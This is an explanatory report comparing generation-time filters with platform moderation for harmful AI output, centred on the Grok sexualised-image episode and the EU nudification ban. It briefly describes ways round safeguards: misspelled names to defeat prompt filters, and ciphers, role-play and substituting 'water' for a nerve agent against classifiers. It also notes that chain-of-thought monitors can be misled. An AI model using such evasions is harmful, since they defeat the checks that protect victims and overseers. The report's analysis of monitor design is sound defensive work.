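# Where to place monitors for harmful AI outputs: at generation or where content spreads

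## Where a monitor can sit between a model and its audience

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video. Some of this output is harmful, such as instructions for making a poison or a fake nude photograph of a classmate. AI companies, online platforms and regulators try to stop it with monitors. A monitor is any check, automated or human, that flags harmful AI output and can trigger a response.

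The AI provider, the company that runs the model, can apply a generation-time filter before or while the output reaches the user. The service where people later post the output can make a platform intervention by removing the post, showing it to fewer people, labelling it, limiting its sharing or sanctioning the account. Regulators are now putting pressure on both AI providers and platforms. An EU ban on "nudification" tools, AI systems that undress people in photographs, applies to the tools themselves and took effect at the start of December 2026, as Vergnolle noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, put pressure on platforms in September, when it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (AI-made pictures,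 video or audio that deliberately misrepresent someone or something).

The best place for a monitor depends on what its operator knows when they act and how much of the harm has yet to happen. Both change as an output moves from the model to its audience.

### From the prompt to the screen

Suppose a user gives a commercial image generator a press photograph of a mayor and asks for a picture of her taking an envelope of cash.

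The provider can first intervene at the prompt, where an input filter examines the user's request, any uploaded photograph and the earlier conversation, and can refuse before the model generates an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for an image generator, describes a language model that compares each request with OpenAI's policies, followed by a monitor that analyses the prompt and uploaded image together for signs of a malicious edit. Refusing at this stage prevents all later harm from that image. But a request is weak evidence of purpose, since the user might be a satirist. The regulator Ofcom acknowledges in its discussion paper *Deepfake Defences* that it is sometimes impossible to tell whether content is a deepfake until someone shares it, and that the judgement is hard even then. Users can also disguise what they want. Microsoft's Designer tool had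 prompt filters against pictures of public figures, but people still used it to make sexually explicit images of Taylor Swift by misspelling her name.

Once the model starts work, the provider can monitor its internal signals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two kinds: the model's internal computations, meaning the numerical activity of the network, and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. These signals might reveal that the model is drawing a recognisable person, but they cannot reveal what the user will do with the picture. Bengio and colleagues add that monitors of internal computations still lack robustness and reliability, and that a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

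A monitor can also check text during generation, because a chatbot's answer usually appears on the screen piece by piece. A streaming filter scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, though the user keeps whatever has already appeared. OpenAI's image checks run before and after generation, so the next check on the mayor's picture would come when it was complete.

That check, a response filter on the finished output, is the last one before anyone outside the provider receives the image. It has more information than any other generation-time filter because it can use both the request and the resulting image. OpenAI tested its whole sequence of checks with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. With one of its two new models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user.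 Because the prompts were adversarial, these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users see such an image.

If the picture gets through, the provider can still review the account afterwards. Unlike a filter on a single request, a reviewer can see what the same user asked for over days or weeks. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, users can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and spread them over separate conversations. Even this record can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

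Account review cannot recall a picture that the user has already saved, but it can prevent the next one and help others act. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that were writing messages for a romance scam and shared its findings with other firms, after which Meta traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. A provider can see in detail what a user asked for but often knows little about where the result went. In the same series of investigations, OpenAI acknowledged that it had only limited visibility into how a group of fake job applicants distributed their material.

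Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, points out that companies between the provider and the user, such as developers who build apps on someone else's model, can add their own precautions, as Snapchat did with its chatbot. All the checks described so far assume that a provider is running the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without the developer's filters.

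### From the upload to the takedown

The user now posts the picture of the mayor, and control passes to the company that runs the platform. That company has not seen the prompt, but it has the image, the caption, and the account that posted it, including its history and followers.

At upload, the platform can compute a hash, a digital fingerprint of the image, and compare it with a database of images already identified as harmful. Ofcom has recommended hash matching against intimate image abuse, alongside keyword detection and behavioural analysis, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*. Hashing works for copies of a known picture but not for a newly made fake, which has no entry in the database. For new pictures, the platform can use forensic software that looks for traces of synthesis, such as inconsistent shadows, or check for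 marks left by the provider. OpenAI attaches provenance metadata to its images and embeds an invisible watermark. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) groups watermarks, metadata, AI labels and context notes as "attribution measures". These give the platform a little of the provider's information about the picture, but editing can strip or weaken them, and proof that a picture is synthetic does not establish whether it is harmful. A block at upload also keeps the picture off only one platform, and the user can try another.

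Some outputs never pass through a social media platform's monitor. OpenAI found that one group of users in China had generated long articles in Spanish that were hostile to the United States, and that Latin American news sites had published them, often the same day.

After a post is uploaded, the feed-ranking software decides which users see it and how prominently. At this stage the platform can leave the mayor's picture up but show it to fewer people. It also learns something about the likely audience, which can matter more than the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A filter that used only the text would have had little basis for telling the two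 groups apart.

Then people reshare the picture. A cascade is the chain of reshares that starts from one post, and reach is the number of different people who see the content. As a cascade grows, the platform can track its speed and shape, and can label the content or restrict further sharing. These measures can prevent only future views. Most research on cascades covers social media posts in general, and people wrote the great majority of those, so the findings apply to AI output only if it spreads in much the same way.

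Finally, somebody may complain, perhaps the mayor herself. Her complaint gives the platform evidence that no earlier monitor had, her word that the pictured event never took place. But it comes late, and the number of people who see the picture depends on the takedown delay, the time between publication and removal. Often nobody complains. In *Deepfake Defences*, Ofcom cites its own research showing that 60% of online users encounter harmful content and only 20% of those would report it.

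The same owner can control both a model and the platform where its outputs spread. Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, has an account on Musk's social media platform X, and from late December 2025 users flooded it with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that it posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which, by the newspaper's conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that images from deleted posts could still be opened through their direct links.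 Musk's companies had access to the prompts, the outputs, the account and the audience, but their monitors still failed, so the division of information between companies cannot fully explain why harmful material gets through.

### Harm on delivery and harm through spread

The mayor's picture does very little damage while it sits on the user's computer, but other outputs have done most of their harm by the time the user has read them.

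Harm on delivery occurs once the person who asked for the output has it. Dangerous instructions are the plainest example, since one capable reader is enough. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that testers asked an image model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially helpful. Self-harm advice is another example, since the reader is also the victim and the advice need never leave the conversation. In both cases a platform has no post to remove. Only a check that acts before or during display can prevent the harm, and account review can at best prevent it from happening again.

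Some outputs, such as fabricated news, cause harm by spreading, and the harm grows with the number of people who see them. Ofcom cites research by Fenimore Harper that found that 143 deepfake adverts featuring Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reached more than 400,000 people on Facebook between December 2023 and January 2024. A platform can prevent most of the harm from such content even after publication if it acts before most of the audience has seen it. Its knowledge of accounts and followers helps it choose which posts to examine.

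Sexualised images of real people also do more harm with each new viewer. The campaign My Image My Choice counted 276,149 deepfake videos of this kind on the leading deepfake sites in 2023, with over four billion views in total. But their harm depends less on wide circulation than that of fabricated news. The person who asked for the image can use it for blackmail without publishing it, and a single message to the victim's school or employer may be enough to humiliate her. Labels help little because, as Ofcom observes, proving that such an image is fake may not change its effect on the victim. Such images are also easier to judge at generation than the picture of the mayor, since a request to undress a real woman in a photograph has few innocent explanations. Ofcom considers preventive filters particularly well suited to these images.

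The best place for a monitor depends partly on how many people the content must reach to do harm, and partly on whether the harm can be recognised from the content alone. Bomb-making instructions can do harm with a single reader, and a filter can often recognise them from the text. A false picture of a bribe has to reach many people, and the provider may not have the facts needed to tell that it is false.

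### What counts as an error

A monitor can flag harmless content as harmful (a false positive) or let harmful content through (a missed case). Midjourney, another image generator, once produced false positives by refusing any prompt that contained certain words for the human reproductive system. Gahntz gives the example of "cervix", a word that a medical illustrator might need. The misspelled requests for Taylor Swift led to missed cases.

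How much these errors matter depends on the base rate, the share of content at a given stage that is harmful. The base rate varies along the path. A provider's filter has to examine every request, and most requests are ordinary, whereas a platform's complaints team examines only posts that someone has objected to. A lower base rate reduces precision, the share of flagged content that is harmful, even if the monitor stays the same, because there are fewer correct flags relative to mistaken ones.

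Advocates of filtering at generation argue that only the provider can act before anyone has the output. Those who would act where content spreads reply that most outputs never spread, and that only the platform can tell which ones are reaching an audience. A third position combines the two and assigns each kind of harm to the monitor that can detect it in time to prevent at least some of it.

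## The case for filtering at generation

AI developers make this case most directly when they write about weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input filter and a response filter that block specific knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, the filters' written principles allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Some models could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of these four kinds. Anthropic's safety policy permits the release of such models only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since nobody can take back instructions that a reader already has. The company wanted better filters "so that we can safely deploy increasingly capable models".

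In child safety, this idea is called "safety by design". eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* describes this as building in safeguards that detect and block harmful behaviour before abuse occurs. The phrase comes from a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026), the blueprint incorporates feedback from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's head, Michelle DeLaune, said that generative AI was "lowering barriers, increasing scale, and enabling new forms of harm". If abuse material has become that easy to make, people removing it piece by piece will fall behind.

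Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the nudification ban, said that "for too long, victims were left to seek a remedy" after they discovered an image, and that "now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

*Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that takedowns, labels and account sanctions deal with one image or one user at a time and leave the tool able to make more such images.

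Together these arguments rest on four premises:

1. An output that a filter stops before delivery leaves no copies to chase.
2. Some harm is complete on delivery, and no platform ever sees it.
3. The provider sees the prompt and the conversation, which reveal the user's intent.
4. One filter covers every place where the user might later post the output.

The Grok episode of December 2025 and January 2026 is a good test of all four, because Musk's companies ran both the generator and the platform.

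### The Grok image episode

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests for similar edits rose sharply. Using data from an analytics company, The New York Times counted 311,762 images produced by Grok's account on X in the nine days before his posts and 4.4 million in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many. Some of the women in the altered photographs were actresses, musicians or popular influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary X users.

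Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that 1.8 million images, 41% of the total, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the centre classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The centre's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers a slightly longer period. The centre also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither method could establish whether the person in the picture had consented.

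The best-known number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate extrapolated from 101 such images in the centre's sample. Vergnolle writes "at least 23,000", but given sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

On 8 January, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, it announced a broader restriction that barred all users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The New York Times found that by 22 January Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private, and Engadget noted reports that the app was still producing images that undressed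 real people.

Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to decide them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) began on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

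The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok on its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

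Legislators took another route with the EU ban on nudification tools, which The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces to the Grok scandal. Breaking the ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Testing the premises

The episode supports the idea that preventing harmful images avoids the need to remove them. Some images remained accessible after the posts containing them were gone, whereas the images that non-paying users could no longer make after 8 January never needed removal. That restriction limited who could use the tool without checking what they asked for, but it acted at generation, as a filter would.

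A refusal prevents only one provider's output, though, and the user may go elsewhere. The day after the EU ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how many users would look for another tool. Usage in January suggests that many would not. Nudification tools had existed long before, yet one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, Mr. Deepfakes, held only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. When a well-known chatbot offered the same service in public with a one-line request, use rose fourteenfold in days. The comparison is loose, because making a video takes more effort than asking for a picture, but much of the demand for the chatbot's pictures was probably casual, and a refusal would have ended it.

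The claim that some harm never appears on any platform is clearly right about weapons instructions, but the public images from Grok are weaker evidence for it. Grok delivered each picture by posting it on X, so a check at upload could have stopped it, as could a check on the model's output. Images made in the private app are better evidence, because X has nothing to check if the user keeps them or sends them straight to the victim.

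Platform law has a similar gap for some chatbots. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that only lets users interact with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom has warned that the law also limits its powers over standalone chatbots that make sexual deepfakes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

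Providers can judge intent better than moderators because they can see the original photograph of a woman and the instruction to undress her. A moderator who sees only the resulting picture of her in a bikini cannot always tell whether she posed for it. Prompts are useful to investigators for the same reason, and in its blueprint OpenAI asks for reports to NCMEC to include the prompts that produced the material.

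But the people who asked Grok for these pictures didn't try to hide what they wanted, while people seeking weapons instructions have good reason to. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters, the most successful participants used ciphers and role-play, or replaced the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". A determined user's intent is therefore harder to detect from a single conversation than a careless user's. Anthropic suggests investigating accounts that repeatedly set off the filters more closely.

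Someone also has to act on the information. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. In her view, Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The episode shows what happens without an effective filter, so it is poor evidence of how well a good one would work. Direct testing is better evidence. In Anthropic's automated trial, filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

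Just Security objects so strongly to geoblocking because of the last premise, that one filter covers every destination. X responded to the outcry partly by blocking certain prompts in certain countries. Users can get round such a block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Somebody in a country with no block can also make a fake picture of a British woman, and it can circulate in Britain within minutes. A worldwide restriction on the model itself would stop the picture wherever the user lived or meant to post it.

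A filter at generation can screen all of a model's outputs only if it covers every way of accessing the model. X restricted Grok's account on its platform but left the Grok app and website open, so a user could make the picture in the app and then upload it to X. Such a filter also does nothing about pictures from other models.

Providers can also keep some influence over content after it is generated by marking the outputs they don't block. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that a grace period in EU law ended on 2 December, so providers of older generative systems must now also mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

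### Regulating the capability or the content

Just Security distinguishes rules about what a system can do, such as safety features and limits on training data, from rules about its outputs, such as removal, labelling and reduced visibility. Platform law developed around output rules because users made the content and platforms hosted it, but Grok made the content itself. Just Security argues that treating each picture as one user's misconduct "treats the symptom rather than the cause". It compares the problem to product liability, where a manufacturer is liable for a dangerous design even though each accident also involves a customer.

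The argument about scale is that moderation work grows with the volume of harmful content. Grok produced roughly 290 images a minute over the 11 days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied. If a human reviewer needed ten seconds for each image, X would have needed about 48 reviewers working around the clock just to look at each one once. However, an automated monitor on the platform could have kept up, so volume alone does not determine where the monitor should go.

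A harder problem for filters is that Just Security's argument, taken strictly, favours changing the model over filtering its output. If a developer keeps certain material out of the training data, the model may never learn to produce the harmful output. A filter leaves that ability in place, so anyone who gets past the filter can use it in full. Developers then have to block each new way round the filter, much as moderators have to remove each new picture. Filters still have one practical advantage over takedowns, because a developer who corrects a filter improves its response to every later request, while a moderator who removes a picture deals only with that picture and, at best, its recognisable copies.

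The EU ban works by controlling access. Under the explanatory recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. But providers may not market a system whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

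The recitals' examples of safeguards include data cleaning, training the model to refuse, and filters on prompts and outputs. To count as adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. This duty implies that some images will get out, even though the law aims to stop them at source.

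### When the use decides the harm

The main objection to filtering at generation is that the same output can be harmful or harmless depending on how someone uses it, as with the mayor's picture, and the provider cannot observe that use. A program that breaks into a computer may serve a thief or a security team testing its own defences. Refusing such requests would fail honest users like the security team, while granting them would also help the thief.

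Advocates reply that some categories are harmful in nearly every use, so the provider does not need to know how an output will be used. Just Security accepts that many capabilities have legitimate applications but calls this "a poor defense" when the harmful use is foreseeable, proportionate controls can reduce it and the harm is severe. It points out that the legitimate applications of explosives do not entitle anyone to sell consumer products that contain them. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Making it more efficiently is not "innovation" to protect, and lawmakers agreed that it was harmful long before AI could produce it.

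The EU had to write exceptions into even these bans. The ban on child abuse material allows for police investigations and for testing whether a model complies. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It does not apply if the person depicted has explicitly consented, and it allows for medical uses such as mammograms, including emergencies in which a patient cannot consent.

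An exception for consent is hard for a filter to apply, because neither the prompt nor the image can prove that the person depicted consented. The recitals therefore reverse the burden. If a provider offers a system for making intimate images, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent. The provider can then refuse by default without guessing at anyone's motives. This inconveniences some legitimate users, which is acceptable where they are few and the harm to victims is grave.

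The same reasoning applies fairly well to detailed instructions for making chemical weapons, since few people have an honest need to get them from a chatbot. It applies poorly to many other outputs. Just Security suggests that regulators might next examine models that write malware, impersonate particular people or produce targeted disinformation. Security defenders regularly use attack code for legitimate purposes, so refusing by default would hinder them far more than it hinders the rare honest user of a nudification tool. Disinformation is even harder to filter, because a fabricated news report and a passage from a novel can contain exactly the same words.

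## The case for acting where content spreads

Unlike the provider, a platform can see whether someone has posted an invented report as news or as fiction. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue in *Moderating Synthetic Content* that AI-generated content threatens people in the same ways as other harmful content, so platforms should judge it by the same rules. They also expect developers to install guardrails, but think these are unlikely to stop all harmful content at source, partly because many image and video tools are designed to make fictional scenes, which someone can later pass off as real.

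People who favor putting the main monitor on the platform believe that harm depends on context and audience, which only the platform can see. They add that most content reaches almost nobody, so a platform can concentrate on the few items that spread. In their view, a platform can also apply its rules to content made with any tool, and respond more mildly than a filter that refuses to generate content.

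### Context and audience

In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat at least one small rock a day. Fisher and colleagues think most people who shared the answer were mocking it, but anyone could post the same sentence as health advice. Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, so a reviewer has to judge how readers will interpret the post, which depends on the caption and on who is posting. Meta also lets people repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, and that purpose may become clear only when they post.

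*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the same point about phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. A phishing email might tell an employee to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, whereas an email service can check the link. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) considers giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data, but rejects the idea because it would create new ways for that data to leak.

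A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote a falsehood, by asking it for accurate news summaries and adding misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

The platform also has incomplete information, since it can see how people are sharing the mayor's picture but not whether she took the envelope. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that models should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, and they call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff. They also consider it much easier for a provider to review an account than to judge one request, partly because an analyst may already have the resulting disinformation campaign as evidence of intent. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to ruling out safeguards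 at either level in advance, since some work best in the model and others where people use it.

### Distribution as the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that the supply of false content does not limit its effect. False stories were cheap to make long before generative AI, and most go unnoticed. Most of the consumption comes from a small group of very active users, who seek out false stories because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. More supply would therefore matter only if some demand were unmet, and the authors see no sign of that. They also note that misleading content is rare beside reliable content. For AI to shift the balance toward misleading content, it would have to raise that content's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content.

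After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted large effects of AI had not appeared. They call getting seen "the main bottleneck" because people's attention is finite and new falsehoods must compete for it.

A 2023 hoax illustrates how distribution can be the bottleneck. Somebody posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. Kapoor and Narayanan's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) attributes the hoax's success to the poster's blue check mark, which made the account look like a news organisation, and to reshares by verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. If Kapoor and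 Narayanan are right, Twitter (now X) could have done more to prevent the panic by controlling who got a check mark than any image generator could have by refusing the prompt.

Two later studies measured how AI-made falsehoods spread on X, using Community Notes, a system in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts that received notes between January 2023 and January 2025 and found that 7.3% contained AI-generated material. These posts received about 16% more reposts and 12% more views than other misleading posts, after the researchers adjusted for topic, format and account size.

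For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about misleading images and videos, up to January 2026. AI had generated 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos, and the numbers were rising. They counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. On average, AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the image posts in the collection, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common.

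These results count against Simon and Altay's doubt that AI content would outperform other false content, and they suggest that supply matters more than the pair argued in 2023. Notes about AI images and videos increased around the time popular generators were released, while notes about conventionally edited ones stayed fairly stable, so the new fakes don't seem to have simply replaced old ones. The evidence is stronger for sexual images, because requests to Grok rose sharply once the tool became well known.

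But an advantage of 16% over other misleading posts is far smaller than the twentyfold shift that Simon, Altay and Mercier had in mind, although they were comparing misleading content with reliable content. Neither study measured what viewers believed. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how believable each post was, and it gave the lowest rating to 77% of the AI posts and 62% of the others. Both datasets also leave out posts that nobody thought worth a note, so they can't be used to estimate how many AI fakes go unseen. The two studies weaken the claim that AI content barely matters, but they don't undermine the claim that a falsehood needs distribution to do wide damage.

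The platform still has to predict which posts will spread. And if the argument from demand is right, and the people most eager for false stories go looking for them, showing those stories to fewer people in the main feed will do little to stop those readers from finding them.

### One set of rules for every tool

Several platforms have written special rules for AI content, and Fisher and colleagues think this is a mistake. Meta's original rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. It would not have covered the mayor's picture, both because it was a still image and because it showed an action rather than speech. A platform that closed such gaps one by one would end up duplicating its whole rulebook for AI. It would also treat two equally damaging fakes differently because one was made in Photoshop.

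General rules also cover material that no AI provider could have stopped. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the videos were authentic recordings with a false caption or context.

A rule aimed specifically at AI content requires the platform to recognise that content, which is becoming harder. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate system was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One specialised detector caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. A rule against harmful deception depends less on detection, though evidence that software made the mayor's picture would still help to show that the scene never happened.

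A platform may also fail to enforce a good rule. X's ban on non-consensual nudity explicitly covers digitally manipulated images, but sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift still circulated there in January 2024. Such images of her drew 47 million views that month.

A platform can also apply a common rule to all content while searching for different kinds in different ways. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made falsehoods tended to come from accounts with fewer followers. A platform that mainly watches its largest accounts would therefore miss more of these falsehoods, and could reasonably adjust its search without changing its rules.

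### What a platform can do to a post

Platforms can act in five main ways, each affecting a different part of the spread. Suppose the mayor's picture first appears in the feeds of 1,000 people, one viewer in 100 reshares it, and each reshare reaches 80 new people. The first 1,000 viewers bring in 800 more, those 800 bring in 640, and so on. The total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5,000 people. These numbers and the effects below are invented, and real interventions may achieve much less.

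**Removal** ends all further views of the post. If the platform removes the picture after 3,000 views, it prevents the remaining 2,000. People can still repost saved copies, on the same platform or another. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that platforms and fact-checkers share digital fingerprints of known deceptive media, so that a second platform can recognise the picture as soon as someone posts it there.

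**Reduced ranking** makes the feed software show the post to fewer people, though anyone who visits the account can still find it. TikTok, for instance, can make a video ineligible for its personalized "For You" feed. Reduced ranking shrinks both the first audience and the audience for each reshare. If it halved both, the picture would reach about 830 people. However, platforms often conceal their ranking decisions, so a user may not know there is anything to appeal.

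**A label** changes what viewers believe and may make them less likely to reshare the post. If it halved the share of viewers who reshared the picture, the total would fall to about 1,670. X shows a note only after raters from different political camps agree that it is helpful. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, the typical AI image had been up for almost 12 hours before anyone proposed a note, so the earliest viewers saw none. Fisher and colleagues also point out that a label saying a chatbot wrote a text may make readers trust it more, because people often expect language models to tell the truth.

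**A sharing limit** acts on the shares that carry content from one user to the next. The platform can switch off the reshare button, ask users to confirm before they share, or cap how many people or groups they can forward a message to. If the platform switched off resharing from the start, the mayor's picture would reach only its first 1,000 viewers, unless people copied it by hand.

**An account sanction**, such as a suspension or ban, mainly prevents further posts. It does little for the mayor unless the platform also removes the picture. Fisher and colleagues think platforms can restrict automated accounts more readily than human ones. Before removing a person's post, the platform has to weigh that person's right to speak, but a bot has no such right, so the platform has to weigh only the audience's interest in seeing the content.

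This range of actions is useful when the platform is unsure. It can label the mayor's picture or show it to fewer people while somebody checks the story, and then reverse the decision. If the provider refuses to generate the picture, a satirist has nothing to post. The provider can also compromise by delivering the picture with a visible mark, but once it has delivered a picture, it cannot easily change its decision after seeing how the public reacts.

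### Harm to a small audience

Most of these actions depend on the post being public. A private message has no feed ranking to reduce, and if the service uses end-to-end encryption, the company cannot read the message and has to rely on the recipient to report it. Closed groups are hardly easier to police, since members who joined for the material have no reason to report it.

Cloned voices, like intimate images, can do harm even when they reach only a few people. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will transform disinformation, but they make exceptions for both. In one voice-cloning fraud, an employee transferred €220,000 to a foreign account, believing his boss had authorised it. In another, the parents of a 39-year-old paid scammers 21,000 Canadian dollars for what they thought were their son's legal fees. Neither fraud involved a post that a social media platform could have removed. Kapoor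 and Narayanan suggest better filtering of scam calls and teaching people to recognise the trick.

Conversations with chatbots raise a similar problem. Simon and Altay review experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's opinions on subjects including vaccines and conspiracy theories. They are somewhat reassured by how hard it is to get an audience to listen, but someone who consults a chatbot is already listening, and the conversation may never lead to a post.

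For biological weapons, the place to act after generation is also outside social media. Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. In 2024 they argued that the necessary information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic later raised the concern that models could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That concern weakens the argument for leaving the model alone, but the case for screening orders remains.

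In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn against relying on a "single chokepoint". They are writing about limits on access to powerful models, which they expect to help for only months before open-weight models catch up. The warning applies equally to a filter with no other defences behind it. But spreading defences across many organisations gives each of them more to do, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly prepared for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

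Acting where content spreads also leaves platforms, fact-checkers and journalists to clean up after products from which AI companies profit. As a partial remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose making the AI companies pay. They cite Stop NCII, a service that helps victims get intimate images removed from several platforms at once. Facebook funded the service and provided its technical infrastructure, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that AI companies could do the same for deepfakes.

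## Checking the prompt, the response, or both

A provider that filters at generation has to choose whether to check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and whether to check the answer while the model is writing it or once it is finished. In one experiment, this choice alone changed the share of prompts that ended in a useful answer from 86% to 46%.

### How the filters work

Most generation-time filters are classifiers, models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. The provider picks a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

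When an input filter blocks a prompt, the user gets a standard refusal and the provider saves the cost of producing an answer. But the filter has to predict what the model would have written. One model might respond to a question about how a poison works with a recipe, while another might respond to the same question with a textbook paragraph.

A response filter checks the model's actual answer, so the provider doesn't have to guess from the prompt what the model will write. The provider holds back the whole answer while the filter scores it, then sends the user either the answer or a refusal. The provider pays to generate every answer, including the ones it discards, and the user has to wait for the check.

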